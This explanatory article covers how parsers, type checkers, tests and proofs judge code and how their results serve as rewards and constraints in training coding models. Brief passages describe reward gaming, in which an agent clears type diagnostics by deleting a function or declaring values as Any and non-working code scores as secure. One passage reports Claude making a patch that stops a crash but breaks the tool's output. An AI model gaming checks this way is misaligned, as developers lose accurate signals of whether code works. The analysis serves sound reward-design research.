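# Program semantics, compilers and test suites as ground truth for training and checking AI models

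## What can be checked in source code, and by what means?

Source code is text that a computer can execute, written by people and, increasingly, by language models in programming languages such as Python or C. These languages have strict rules, so a machine can determine without a human reader whether code is well formed, what it returns on a given input and, in some cases, whether it meets a stated requirement on every input. AI developers use these results as ground truth, which means they treat them as correct when they train a model or judge its work. The results come from different tools, some of which establish far more than others.

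A small Python function makes the differences visible. Its task is to return the largest number in a list.

```python
def largest(xs: list[int]) -> int:
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The function sets `best` to 0, goes through the list `xs`, replaces `best` with any element that exceeds it, and returns the final value. On [3, 1, 2] it correctly returns 3. On [-5, -2] no element exceeds 0, so it returns 0, which is not in the list, instead of the correct answer, -2.

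### What each tool decides

A parser checks whether a text follows the grammar of the language. It groups characters into words and symbols and builds a tree that records how they nest. In `largest`, for example, the comparison is inside the loop, which is inside the function. The parser would reject the code if the colon after `for x in xs` were missing. It accepts `largest`, but it would also accept a version that returned 0 for every list, because it doesn't check what the code computes.

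A type checker examines the kinds of value that a program combines. Pierce (2002), in *Types and Programming Languages*, describes a type system as a practical method for "proving the absence of certain program behaviors" by classifying each phrase according to the values it computes. The annotations in `largest` declare that it takes a list of integers and returns an integer, and a checker can confirm that `best` holds an integer throughout. If the first line set `best` to the word "zero", the checker would report an error because the program would compare a number with text. But the actual fault passes, because 0 is an integer, just as -2 is. This limit is general, and Pierce notes that most type systems cannot even guarantee that a divisor is non-zero. Parsing and type checking are both static checks, meaning they examine the program without running it.

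A compiler translates source code into a lower-level language, usually the machine's own instructions, and typically parses and type-checks it on the way. When programmers say that code "compiles", they mean it passed those static checks. According to *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the software security firm Trail of Bits, compilers translate a program faithfully but do not try to prove it correct. The compiled version of `largest` therefore still returns 0 on [-5, -2].

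An interpreter executes the program directly, which shows what it does on one particular input. For example, `largest` returns 0 when run on [-5, -2]. The interpreter doesn't flag this as a mistake because it has no information about what the function is supposed to do.

A test suite supplies that information for chosen inputs. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) breaks a test into an input, the program, its output, and an oracle, which decides whether the output is right. Its example is a function that recognises leap years. Given 1900, the function returns "false", and to approve that answer the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year (it is divisible by 100 but not by 400). The source can be a written description of the intended behaviour, a second program for the same task, an earlier version of the program, a person, or a language model's own knowledge.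 It can also be the code under test, but then the oracle cannot detect bugs already in that code. A tool that recorded the current outputs of `largest` as the expected ones would record 0 for [-5, -2], and the resulting test would fail if anybody fixed the function.

The crudest oracle accepts any program that does not crash. It would have accepted a faulty patch that Trail of Bits describes from its own work. A user of Vendetect, the company's tool for finding copied code, hit a crash and asked the AI model Claude to fix it. Claude rewrote a central function, which stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output and the unit tests (small tests of individual functions) failed. The original function was correct. The crash came from two files whose names differed only in capitalization, on a file system that ignores the difference.

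A proof checker requires more from its user, who must supply a specification (a precise statement of what the program must do) and a formal proof that the program meets it. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. Pierce observes that if type annotations encoded a full proof of correctness, the type checker would in effect become a proof checker. A natural specification for `largest` has two clauses: the result is at least as large as every element, and the result occurs in the list. (It must also exclude the empty list, which has no largest element.) The second clause is false for [-5, -2], where `largest` returns 0, so nobody can prove it. The first clause is provable and holds even for this list, since 0 is at least as large as -5 and -2, so a specification with only that clause would not expose the fault.

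### What the program means in the first place

Any verdict about a program's behaviour assumes that the language gives the program one definite behaviour. For most languages, the authority is a prose manual together with whatever the common compilers or interpreters do. The Python documentation's *Introduction* explains that the manual uses English rather than formal rules for everything except syntax and lexical analysis (the splitting of text into words and symbols). It warns that someone who knew Python only from the manual and tried to rebuild it would probably end up with a different language. C is defined even less precisely. Pierce argues that its manual does not amount to a definition, since some programs behave differently depending on how a particular compiler arranges memory.

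A formal semantics uses mathematical rules instead of prose to define what every program in a language does. For example, Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) gives a rule that "while B do S" means the same as "if B holds, do S, and then do the whole loop again". With a rule like this for each construct, a claim about a program becomes a precise mathematical statement that one can try to prove.

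Two languages' rules can differ even on a single line of code, and only someone who knows both sets of rules can describe the difference. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to an integer. All three wrote `return n + 1`. Python integers have no maximum, however, while C leaves the result undefined when a signed integer exceeds its maximum. Trail of Bits treats this as a change of meaning that the models missed. That seems slightly harsh, since C's rules permit any result in that case and the Python version therefore violates none of them. But the translation may lose a result that the original programmer got from one particular compiler and relied on.

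### False accepts and false rejects

A check can pass a wrong program, which is a false accept, or fail a right one, which is a false reject. If a developer took type checking as evidence of correctness, `largest` would be a false accept. Pierce's example of a false reject is a program of the form "if *complex test* then 5 else *type error*". If the complex test is always true, the program always returns 5, but the type checker rejects it because it cannot establish from the text that the error is never reached. Tests can also produce false rejects. If the task never mentioned empty lists, a test that requires 0 for an empty list fails a correct version of `largest` that reports an error instead.

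*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines soundness and completeness for test oracles. Let D be an oracle that returns true or false for an observed behaviour *a*, and let G be an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), which rules out false accepts, and complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), which rules out false rejects. In general, no oracle is both. Barr and colleagues reserve "ground truth" for G, which they say nobody can know except in trivial cases, whereas AI developers have only some D and use it as if it were G.

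### Why no checker settles every question

No checker can read any program and always report correctly whether it is correct. This follows from a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In terms of programs, the theorem is that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given property. This holds for any property of what programs do, as distinct from how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack.

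A perfect checker for the property in the running example, "returns the largest element of every non-empty list", would let somebody determine whether any program A stops on a given input. They could write a new function that first runs A on that input, discards the result, and then finds the largest element of its own list by a correct method. This function is correct if A stops and incorrect if A runs for ever, because it then never returns anything. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether another program stops, so no program can be a perfect checker for this property.

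The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove particular programs correct. Practical tools work within this limit by accepting some limitation of their own. Type checkers reject some correct programs, and test suites pass some incorrect ones. Proof checkers mechanically confirm each step of a proof but leave the hard part, finding the proof, to a person or another program.

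### Samples and proofs

SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as checking that a program behaves as expected on a finite set of cases, chosen from a usually infinite range of possible executions. Testing every case can be impractical even when the range is finite. In his notes, Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It had 2^54 possible inputs, about 18 million billion, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds that when there are few enough inputs to try them all, doing so does amount to a proof.

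Whether tests catch the fault in `largest` depends on which inputs they use. The single test [3, 1, 2] executes every line of the function and takes the `if` both ways, so a tool that measures coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise, would report 100%. But the fault appears only when every number in the list is negative. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how to tell AI systems what to build, notes that when the developer and the model miss the same edge case, the unit tests pass and the code is still wrong. It recommends property-based testing, in which the tester states a general rule and a tool checks it on thousands of random inputs. That would probably expose the fault here, although the odds depend on how the tool generates lists. If it draws whole numbers evenly from -100 to 100, about one in eight three-element lists will be entirely negative, but fewer than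 one in a thousand ten-element lists will be.

A proof covers all lists at once. The method, which Dijkstra demonstrated on similar loops, is to find a statement that stays true after each pass through the loop. Here the statement is that after the loop has processed the first *k* elements, `best` equals max(0, x₁, …, x_k). It holds for *k* = 0 because `best` starts at 0. If it holds for *k*, it holds for *k* + 1, since the loop replaces `best` exactly when the next element is larger. So for a list of any length, the function returns the maximum of 0 and the elements. This is correct if at least one element is zero or more, and wrong otherwise. The proof identifies every input on which the program fails, which no number of passing tests could do. It also shows how to fix the program, by starting `best` at the first element.

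Proving even a simple loop correct takes a lot of work. Dijkstra admitted that the length of such proofs infuriated him, and he did not suggest that programmers write one for every simple loop. But in the same notes he explained why small doubts matter in large programs. If each of N components is correct with probability *p*, the probability that the whole program is correct is roughly *p*^N. A program with a hundred components, each 99% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

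### How a language model writes code, and what a score changes

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It writes a program by repeatedly drawing a token according to those probabilities and appending it to the text. It is first trained to predict existing text, including code, which teaches it what code usually looks like. A line such as `best = 0` is common. Because the draws involve chance, the same request made twice will probably yield different code, as Trail of Bits complains.

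Reinforcement learning uses that variation. The developer gives the model a task, collects several attempts, and runs a check that gives each attempt a numerical reward. In the simplest scheme, a program gets 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more probable. After many thousands of tasks, the model writes passing programs more often. Developers call the reward verifiable when it comes from running a check rather than from asking a person or another model. In a review of the year that Willison (2025) quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described training on such rewards as the major new stage that developers added in 2025.

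The network gets only the number from the check. If the only test is [3, 1, 2], the faulty `largest` and a correct version both score 1, so training on that score does not favor the correct version.

Developers use checks to filter finished output as well as to train models. The model writes many programs and the developer keeps those that pass, which leaves the model unchanged. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, describes a program-repair system called Repairity, which ranks candidate repairs by a learned preference score and runs the code mainly to screen out incorrect examples while collecting data. Developers also use checks to measure progress, through benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with tests, on which a model's score is the share of problems it solves.

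A false accept does different damage in each use. In training, it reinforces a mistake that the model may repeat in other programs. In a benchmark, it inflates the score, and the inflation will go unnoticed if the developer trained on the same tests. In a filter, it lets a bad program through, and how often this happens depends on the model as much as on the tests. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the model's attempts are correct, about 95% of the programs that pass are correct. If the task is so hard that only one attempt in a hundred is correct, only about 17% of the programs that pass are correct.

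### What other kinds of text lack

Despite these errors, code is well suited to training AI models. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that a task is easy to train on to the extent that people agree on what a good solution is, each solution can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the results closely match real quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree. A function with a good test suite does well on most of these counts. Everyone agrees that -2 is the largest number in [-5, -2], and a computer can check thousands of attempts in parallel almost instantly. The weak point is how closely the test results match real quality, which depends on who chose the tests.

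Essays have no such check, and Wei notes that verifying every statement in one may take longer than writing it. Researchers who train models on prose therefore use substitutes, even when the prose is about code. Masud and colleagues found that the usual reward for systems that describe programs in English measures overlap with the wording of a reference description, which captures shared words better than shared meaning. A description of `largest` as returning "the largest element of the list" would score very well but be false. The other common substitute is a second model that acts as judge. It is inexpensive to run, but Masud and colleagues warn that its verdicts may drift as models change, whereas a test gives the same program the same result every time, provided that the program and its surroundings are predictable. Checking advice may be slow however much is spent on it. In Wei's example,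 anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

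## What can compilers and type checkers catch before a program runs?

Static checks need no test inputs or expected results, and they can locate a mistake before anyone runs the program. They catch syntax errors, undeclared names, calls with missing arguments, values of the wrong type and, in many languages, functions that may end without returning a value. Language models make all of these mistakes, but not equally often. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025), six models wrote programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with a type system. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

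The simplest way to use a static check is to run it on the finished program and return the error messages to the model for another attempt. Developers can also apply the check while the model is writing, so that errors never enter the program, or use its results as a training reward.

### Checking every token as the model writes

In constrained decoding, a checker can block individual tokens as a model generates text. The model samples a token as usual, and a program called a completion engine checks whether the text with that token added could still be completed into a valid program. If not, the engine sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others and samples again. Resampling takes little compute because the network has already computed the probabilities. The model can stop only when the text is a complete, valid program.

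Let L be the set of valid programs. The engine has to decide whether a text *s* is in the prefix language of L, meaning that adding some text *s′* (possibly empty) to the end of *s* gives a program in L. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it checks whole programs. It would reject the first half of a correct function because the second half was missing.

Mündler and colleagues illustrate the method with a half-written function that should report whether a piece of text represents an integer:

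```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The second line converts the text to a number and stores it as `num`. But the built-in function `parseInt` requires text (a "string") as its first argument. An engine that checks only TypeScript's grammar accepts four of the following five continuations, while one that also checks types accepts only one.

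| Continuation | Grammar only | Grammar and types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | reject | reject | a parenthesis is still open |
| `ber` | accept | reject | this makes `number`, a name that no line declares |
| `()` | accept | reject | `num` is a number, and the program cannot call it |
| `, 10)` | accept | reject | `parseInt` would receive a number instead of a string |
| `.toString()` | accept | accept | this converts `num` to a string |

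Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, which does not compile. With the type constraint, it wrote `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

The engine behind this is a prefix automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. Each state records the position in the grammar, the variables declared so far with their types, and the type that the current expression must end up with. The automaton can be in several states at once, because half-written code can often be read in more than one way. By definition, every state it can reach has some path to a complete, well-typed program, so the program can still be completed as long as at least one state remains after a new character. If none remains, the engine rejects the token.

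After `num` in the example, the state records an expression of type number where a string is required. The engine then searches for a chain of operations that leads from number to string. Every number has a `toString` function that returns a string, so the search succeeds and `.toString` stays available. Some operations lead to ever more complicated function types, and an unlimited search might never end, so Mündler and colleagues made the engine skip very complicated types. As a result, it rejects some beginnings that have a valid ending, though it never accepts one that has none, which makes it sound but incomplete in the terms Barr and colleagues use for test oracles.

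### Far fewer compilation errors, slightly more correct programs

The experiments used TypeScript versions of 159 problems from HumanEval and 384 from MBPP, a similar collection of short tasks. They tested six models: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), DeepSeek Coder 33B, CodeLlama 34B and Qwen2.5 32B. All are small and old by the standards of late 2026. When the models wrote programs from a description, the type constraint removed an average of 75% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. A perfect grammar constraint would have removed 9% and 5%.

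Functional correctness, the share of programs that pass all the unit tests, rose much less. The average relative gain was 3.5% for writing from a description and 5% for translating from Python. On HumanEval, Gemma 2 2B went from 29.1% to 30.2% and Qwen2.5 32B from 79.6% to 81.8%. The gain could not have been large, because most failing programs compiled even without the constraint. Only 17 of the 636 HumanEval programs that Qwen2.5 wrote without constraints failed to compile, so fixing all of them would have added less than three percentage points. The constraint was more useful for repairing programs that did not compile, raising correctness by 37% on average.

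In some cases, satisfying the type checker leads to the right answer. DeepSeek Coder wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor smaller than the number itself. The loop was correct, but the function had no return value for when the loop found no divisor. The type rules require the function to return a number on every path, so the engine made the model add another statement, and the model wrote `return 1`. That was correct, but the type rules would have accepted any number, such as `return 7`.

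Type-constrained decoding guarantees a well-typed program only if the model finishes writing it. In one HumanEval task, the constraints stopped CodeLlama from calling `sort` on a number. The model called `toString` instead, then kept adding string operations until it reached its output limit. Mündler and colleagues found that such loops caused the remaining compilation errors.

The method also slows generation, although the first token drawn was acceptable in 99.4% of cases for Gemma 2 2B. The median program took 39% longer to generate on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP, with an engine that its developers had not optimized. *ChopChop* (2025), a general framework for constraining what programs mean, adds tens to a couple of hundred milliseconds per token, on hardware where a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama takes 81 milliseconds to produce one. Constraints on grammar alone now add almost no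 time. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) computes in advance which tokens each kind of parser state allows, and generates Java, Go, Python and JSON (a common data format) at close to the unconstrained speed.

### How a constraint can make programs worse

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (June 2026), Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues tested the same engine on the same six models and got the opposite result for correctness. They generated about 100,000 programs, with ten runs for each model and setting. In almost every comparison, the models passed the tests more often without the constraint. At the least random setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it, and Gemma 2 2B fell from 35.7% to 32.0%. The constraint even lowered the share of Qwen2.5's programs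 that compiled, from 98.1% to 90.9%, mainly because the model never finished writing some programs.

The cause was that the engine covers only part of TypeScript. Among other things, it leaves out programmer-defined types and forward references, which are uses of a function before its definition. In one HumanEval task, the program must count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B called a helper named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which is legal TypeScript and a sensible way to organize the code. With the constraint, the model wrote `is`, but the engine blocked `Palindrome` because no such function existed yet. The model could continue only with a built-in function whose name began with `is`, so it wrote `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is "not a number". It then defined an unused helper, `isN`, and the resulting program was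 well typed but wrong.

Of 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that the real TypeScript compiler accepted, the engine rejected 982, or 23%. Biagiola and colleagues also measured how likely the model was to produce the constrained programs on its own. At the least random setting, these programs were significantly less probable than unconstrained ones on 22% of tasks on average, and more probable on only 2%. There was no meaningful difference in probability when both methods solved a problem. Blocking a token makes the model continue from text it would hardly ever have produced, so its next tokens are less likely to be good.

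The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Mündler and colleagues wanted to estimate what an engine for the whole of TypeScript would achieve, so they kept every unconstrained program that compiled and regenerated only the others under the constraint. A false reject by their engine therefore could not harm a program that already compiled. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraint from the first token of every program, so each false reject could spoil a good solution. This difference probably explains most of the gap between the results. With a partial engine, it therefore seems sensible to let the model write freely, run the real compiler, and use the constraint only if compilation fails.

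To isolate the effect of incompleteness, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple configuration file format for which they could write a grammar that accepts every well-formed document. With this complete constraint, Gemma 2 2B matched the reference document exactly in 48.1% of cases, up from 31.3%. Qwen2.5 32B gained one percentage point, and the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next, with 80 billion parameters, gained nothing because it already made almost no syntax errors. They then made one change to the grammar, prohibiting the optional space before an equals sign. The space doesn't affect a TOML document's meaning, but models nearly always write it. Exact matches by Qwen3-Coder-Next dropped from 62.5% to 1.9%, and most of its attempts ran until the time limit. Prohibiting comments made no difference.

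### A language in which scripts cannot crash

Biagiola and colleagues had trouble because TypeScript is large and the engine covered only part of it. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, restricted the language instead. They wanted a model to invent new spells and effects for a dungeon game during play, when no programmer is there to fix a crash. Their language, sLua, is a strictly typed version of the scripting language Lua. It has no data structures that grow, no empty references and no functions that call themselves, and it limits how often a loop can repeat. Li and colleagues could prove that every script their method finishes generating will terminate and run without errors, because of these limits and the careful design of the 55 functions through which scripts act on the game.

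This is a much stronger guarantee than a type checker gives for an ordinary language. It doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, which applies to languages that can express any computation. Every sLua program terminates, so the checker doesn't have to decide whether a given program will. Many useful programs can't be written in sLua, but this matters less for game scripts because most of them are simple.

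Li and colleagues asked for eight sets of spells, ten times each. Their method, running on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder, had the highest success rate and failed only when the model repeated itself endlessly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model writing without constraints but with a chance to correct its errors, produced slightly more sets in the top quality band, 38 of 80 against 33. The constrained model generated 7.6 tokens per second, compared with 18.9 for the unconstrained one. The proof covers only crashes and endless loops. To check whether a script did what its description said, such as poison a target, Li and colleagues had Claude compare the two and give a score.

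### Static checks as rewards

A constraint leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas a reward changes what it tends to write. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a reward for coding agents, which are models that edit a project in many small steps. The information comes from compilers and from language servers, the programs that supply a code editor with error messages and with the location of each definition. After step *t*, let D be the number of diagnostics (reported errors and warnings), S a value from 0 to 1 for how safely the agent can apply its planned edit, and A a value from 0 to 1 for how confidently the tool has identified the piece of code that the agent means. These combine into a potential:

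Φ(t) = −w_D·D + w_S·S + w_A·A

The reward for a step is the change in this potential, minus a penalty if a tool reports a failure:

r(t) = γ·Φ(t) − Φ(t−1) − w_E·E

E is 1 after a tool failure and 0 otherwise. The weights w set the importance of each part, and γ, which Zhang's examples set to 1, discounts later results. In one example, an agent plans to rename a function. Diagnostics fall from 5 to 2, safety rises from 0 to 1, confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94, and no tool fails. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924. A step that improves nothing and causes an editing conflict gets a reward of −0.5.

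The proposal rewards changes in a potential, rather than the diagnostic count itself, because increases and decreases cancel out. If γ is 1 and no tool fails, the rewards of all the steps add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so an agent gains nothing by introducing three errors and then fixing them. But the sum still measures only diagnostics, safety and confidence, and an agent could remove all the diagnostics in a faulty function by deleting the function. Zhang therefore presents the reward as a supplement to a score for completing the task. Zhang proves properties of the reward but doesn't report training a model with it.

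Biagiola and colleagues trained models on a static check alone. They used problems on which the type engine had rejected more than 90% of a model's solutions, and gave each new attempt a reward of 1 if it passed the engine and 0 if it did not. When Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints, the share of its HumanEval programs that compiled rose from 91.8% to 97.9%, but the share that passed the tests fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. On MBPP, compilation rose from 87.1% to 95.1% and correctness fell from 50.4% to 48.5%. They attribute the loss to rewarding well-typed programs whether or not they work. Some of it may come from the engine's false rejects, since the training discouraged legitimate features such as forward references. The larger Qwen2.5 32B stayed within a point of its earlier correctness on both benchmarks. When the engine constrained its output, its HumanEval score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%,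 because it had learned to avoid what the engine blocks.

Security analysers are static checks that search code for risky constructs. For example, Bandit, an analyser for Python, flags the function `eval` because it executes any text it receives as code. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a reward that gave 60% of the weight to working code and 40% to a clean report from Bandit. On the 20 test problems, Bandit found nothing to flag in any program from any version of the model, including the version trained without the security reward, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that reward would make code safer.

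The same experiment shows a weakness in any reward for having no findings. Only 45% of the starting model's programs were valid Python, yet all of them counted as clean. In an earlier comparison of three larger models, Sijwali and Saha found that the model with the highest share of clean programs, 99.7%, also wrote valid Python least often, at 20%. Code that does nothing contains no vulnerabilities, so a security score is useful only for programs that also work.

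### Do models write better programs in strictly typed languages?

A model might do better in a language with more static checks, if those checks catch its mistakes. In a statically typed language such as TypeScript, Java or Rust, the compiler checks types before the program runs. In a dynamically typed language such as Python, type errors appear only during the run, unless the programmer adds type annotations and uses a separate checker. Willison (2026), a programmer for more than 25 years, wrote that he used to resist type annotations because they slowed him down, but finds them much more attractive now that an agent writes the code. The blog post *The Compiler Is the Cheapest Eval You'll Ever Run* (tianpan.co, 2026) adds that the Rust compiler's detailed error messages, written to teach people, also work well as instructions to a model.

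Data from one company's code fit this argument. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports the share of a project's changes that repaired earlier work. While the company used Claude Opus, repairs made up 42% of 48 TypeScript changes and 48% of 95 Python changes, a gap that could easily be chance. After it switched to GLM, which it ran on its own machines, the shares rose to 63% for TypeScript and 87% for Python. The paper's explanation is that the TypeScript compiler exposed some of the weaker model's errors while the agent was still working, so they didn't need separate repairs later. That is plausible, but the comparison didn't use the same tasks in both languages. The Python work may have been harder, or may have changed more between the two periods.

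In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) gave the same 100 short programming problems to agents based on five models and had them solve each one in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for 2,000 runs in total. After controlling for difficulty, the language had a large effect on token use. All three statically typed languages differed significantly from Python, and OCaml, the least widely used of the four, differed most. In unfamiliar languages, the agents repeatedly wrote programs that did not compile and sometimes worked out a solution in Python first. A strict compiler gives more feedback, but the model has to use tokens to respond to it, and a model that has seen little code in the language needs more attempts.

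Tests on larger programs haven't shown a clear advantage for static or dynamic typing either. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a complete decoder for the Zstandard compression format in many languages, using the published specification but without access to the tests. Dynamically typed languages did somewhat better for their cost at a medium effort setting, but neither they nor statically typed languages were ahead at the highest setting. On a second task, a reconstruction of the document converter Pandoc, typing again had little relation to the results. Widely used languages tended to do better than obscure ones on both tasks. Two tasks are too few to be conclusive, but together with the OCaml result they suggest that a model's familiarity with a language matters at least as much as the strictness of its compiler.

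### What a type checker does not see

The faulty function `largest` from the previous section passes a type check, and so would a function that returned the smallest element, the sum or the length of the list. If an agent repaired `largest` by starting `best` at the first element instead of 0, the checker would report no diagnostics before or after the repair, so the diagnostic part of Zhang's reward would be zero. Python's type checkers also would not report that the repaired function crashes on an empty list.

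The errors that remain after type checking depend on the language. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyzes 86,726 errors in programs written by seven models. It notes that C and C++ allow memory faults, such as writing past the end of a block of data, which Java and Python largely prevent. Errors in Java and Python are more often misused library functions, faulty logic and forgotten special cases. C's static types do not rule out memory faults, and a brief search found them in every C version of Pandoc that the GPT-5.6 agents had written.

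Type checkers also reject some programs that would work. Gemma 2 9B wrote a TypeScript function that starts with an empty list and adds elements to it. The compiler gave the empty list a type that can never contain anything, so it reported an error where the code first adds an element. The code would have run correctly, and Mündler and colleagues note that this behavior confuses even expert programmers. Stating the list's type explicitly fixed the error.

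A less careful remedy is to switch the check off. In Python, a value declared as `Any` can be used in any way without the checker reporting an error. If the input of `largest` were declared as `Any` instead of a list of integers, the call `largest(5)` would pass the type check and then crash, because a program cannot loop over a single number. The post on tianpan.co describes every `Any` as code that the check cannot cover. This matters especially in training, because the diagnostic part of Zhang's reward gives 0.5 for each error that disappears, whether the agent corrected the code or declared the value as `Any`. Some type checkers have stricter settings that report explicit uses of `Any`, and a developer who rewards a model for clean type checks would need to turn them on.

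## How are test results turned into a training signal?

The simplest reward from a test suite gives credit only for a perfect result. To write it as a formula, suppose the suite T contains inputs I₁ to I_m with expected outputs O₁ to O_m, and Exec(C, I) is the output of program C on input I. The reward is then:

R(C, T) = 1 if Exec(C, I_j) = O_j for every j from 1 to m, and 0 otherwise

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a program that passes 99 tests out of 100 gets the same 0 as one that doesn't run. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, point out that this reward is reliable only if the tests are complete and the expected outputs are right. In practice, developers use whatever tests they have, which may not meet these conditions.

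### How a group of attempts becomes an update

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy task nearly every attempt earns it. Group-relative methods therefore compare attempts at the same task. The model writes G programs, the tests give them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each program's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean:

A_i = r_i − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters θ to make programs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It moves θ in the direction Σ A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x), where A_i is the advantage of program y_i and π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that program for task x. Every token in a program gets the same advantage, including tokens that had no effect on the result.

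Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the function `largest`, the only test is [3, 1, 2], and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25, so each passing program gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. If one of the two passing programs is correct and the other is the faulty version that starts `best` at 0, the algorithm reinforces both equally. If [-5, -2] were added to the suite, only the correct program would pass, so it would get +0.875 and the faulty version would get −0.125 like the rest. False rejects also distort the signal, since a correct program that fails a bad test gets a negative advantage.

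The most common method of this kind, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example with two passes, this turns +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. The division gives more weight to rare successes, so a single pass among eight attempts gets about +2.65. A related method, RLOO, skips the division and compares each program with the mean of the others, which for a group of eight multiplies every undivided advantage by 8/7. Neither method requires training a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward.

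Because tests are incomplete, failing them is stronger evidence that a program is wrong than passing them is that it is right. Xu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, using only the public tests as a reward. Its first-attempt solve rate under the full tests rose from 26.0% to 33.8%, but its average on three other benchmarks rose only from 13.8% to 14.3%. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also reports that the gains from the training algorithm GRPO under incomplete tests did not carry over to unseen code benchmarks, while methods that learn mainly from failing programs kept clear gains.

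### Tasks on which every attempt fails

If all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as *q*^G + (1 − *q*)^G, where *q* is the probability that each attempt passes and *G* is the number of attempts. For eight attempts, that is 43% when *q* is 0.1, 66% when *q* is 0.05 and 92% when *q* is 0.01. If a developer sampled 64 programs instead, a task with *q* = 0.05 would give no signal only about 4% of the time, but each update would need eight times as many attempts.

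Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty is a remedy that takes fewer resources. *Rufus-Air* (2026) removed the tasks that its model solved reliably or never solved, which left about 4,000. During training, the developers also dropped groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, and sampled extra tasks to refill the batch. A curriculum puts easier tasks first, so that the model has some chance of solving the harder ones when it reaches them. Mehta and colleagues trained first on 1,000 tasks that involved changing existing projects, then on 700 slightly harder tasks that an agent completes on the command line.

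Developers can also let the model read the test results and revise its program before the final score. Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, report that their best model solved 45.2% of 26 C++ tasks in the first round of tests and 61.5% within two rounds. Six of the tasks had been in its training data and the evaluation used selected trials, so the absolute scores are probably too high. But the gain from the second round illustrates how feedback can turn a group of failed attempts into one with some successes. In training over several rounds, the algorithm normally updates the model only on the tokens the model wrote, not on the test output it read.

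### Why partial credit often disappoints

Giving partial credit is the obvious way to address sparse rewards. A program that passes *k* of *K* tests gets a pass-rate reward of *k*/*K*, so programs that each fail at least one test can still get different scores.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the pass-rate reward with the all-or-nothing one on 3,521 programming problems, using three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. With GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the pass-rate reward helped early in training, but its lead had disappeared by the end. The model then solved 40.9% of test problems on the first attempt, compared with 40.6% for the all-or-nothing reward. With 16 attempts per problem, the pass-rate reward did worse, at 55.6% compared with 57.6%. For Qwen3-4B, it did worse even on the first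 attempt, at 44.2% compared with 46.4%. Giving harder tests more weight, or starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing later, didn't reliably help either.

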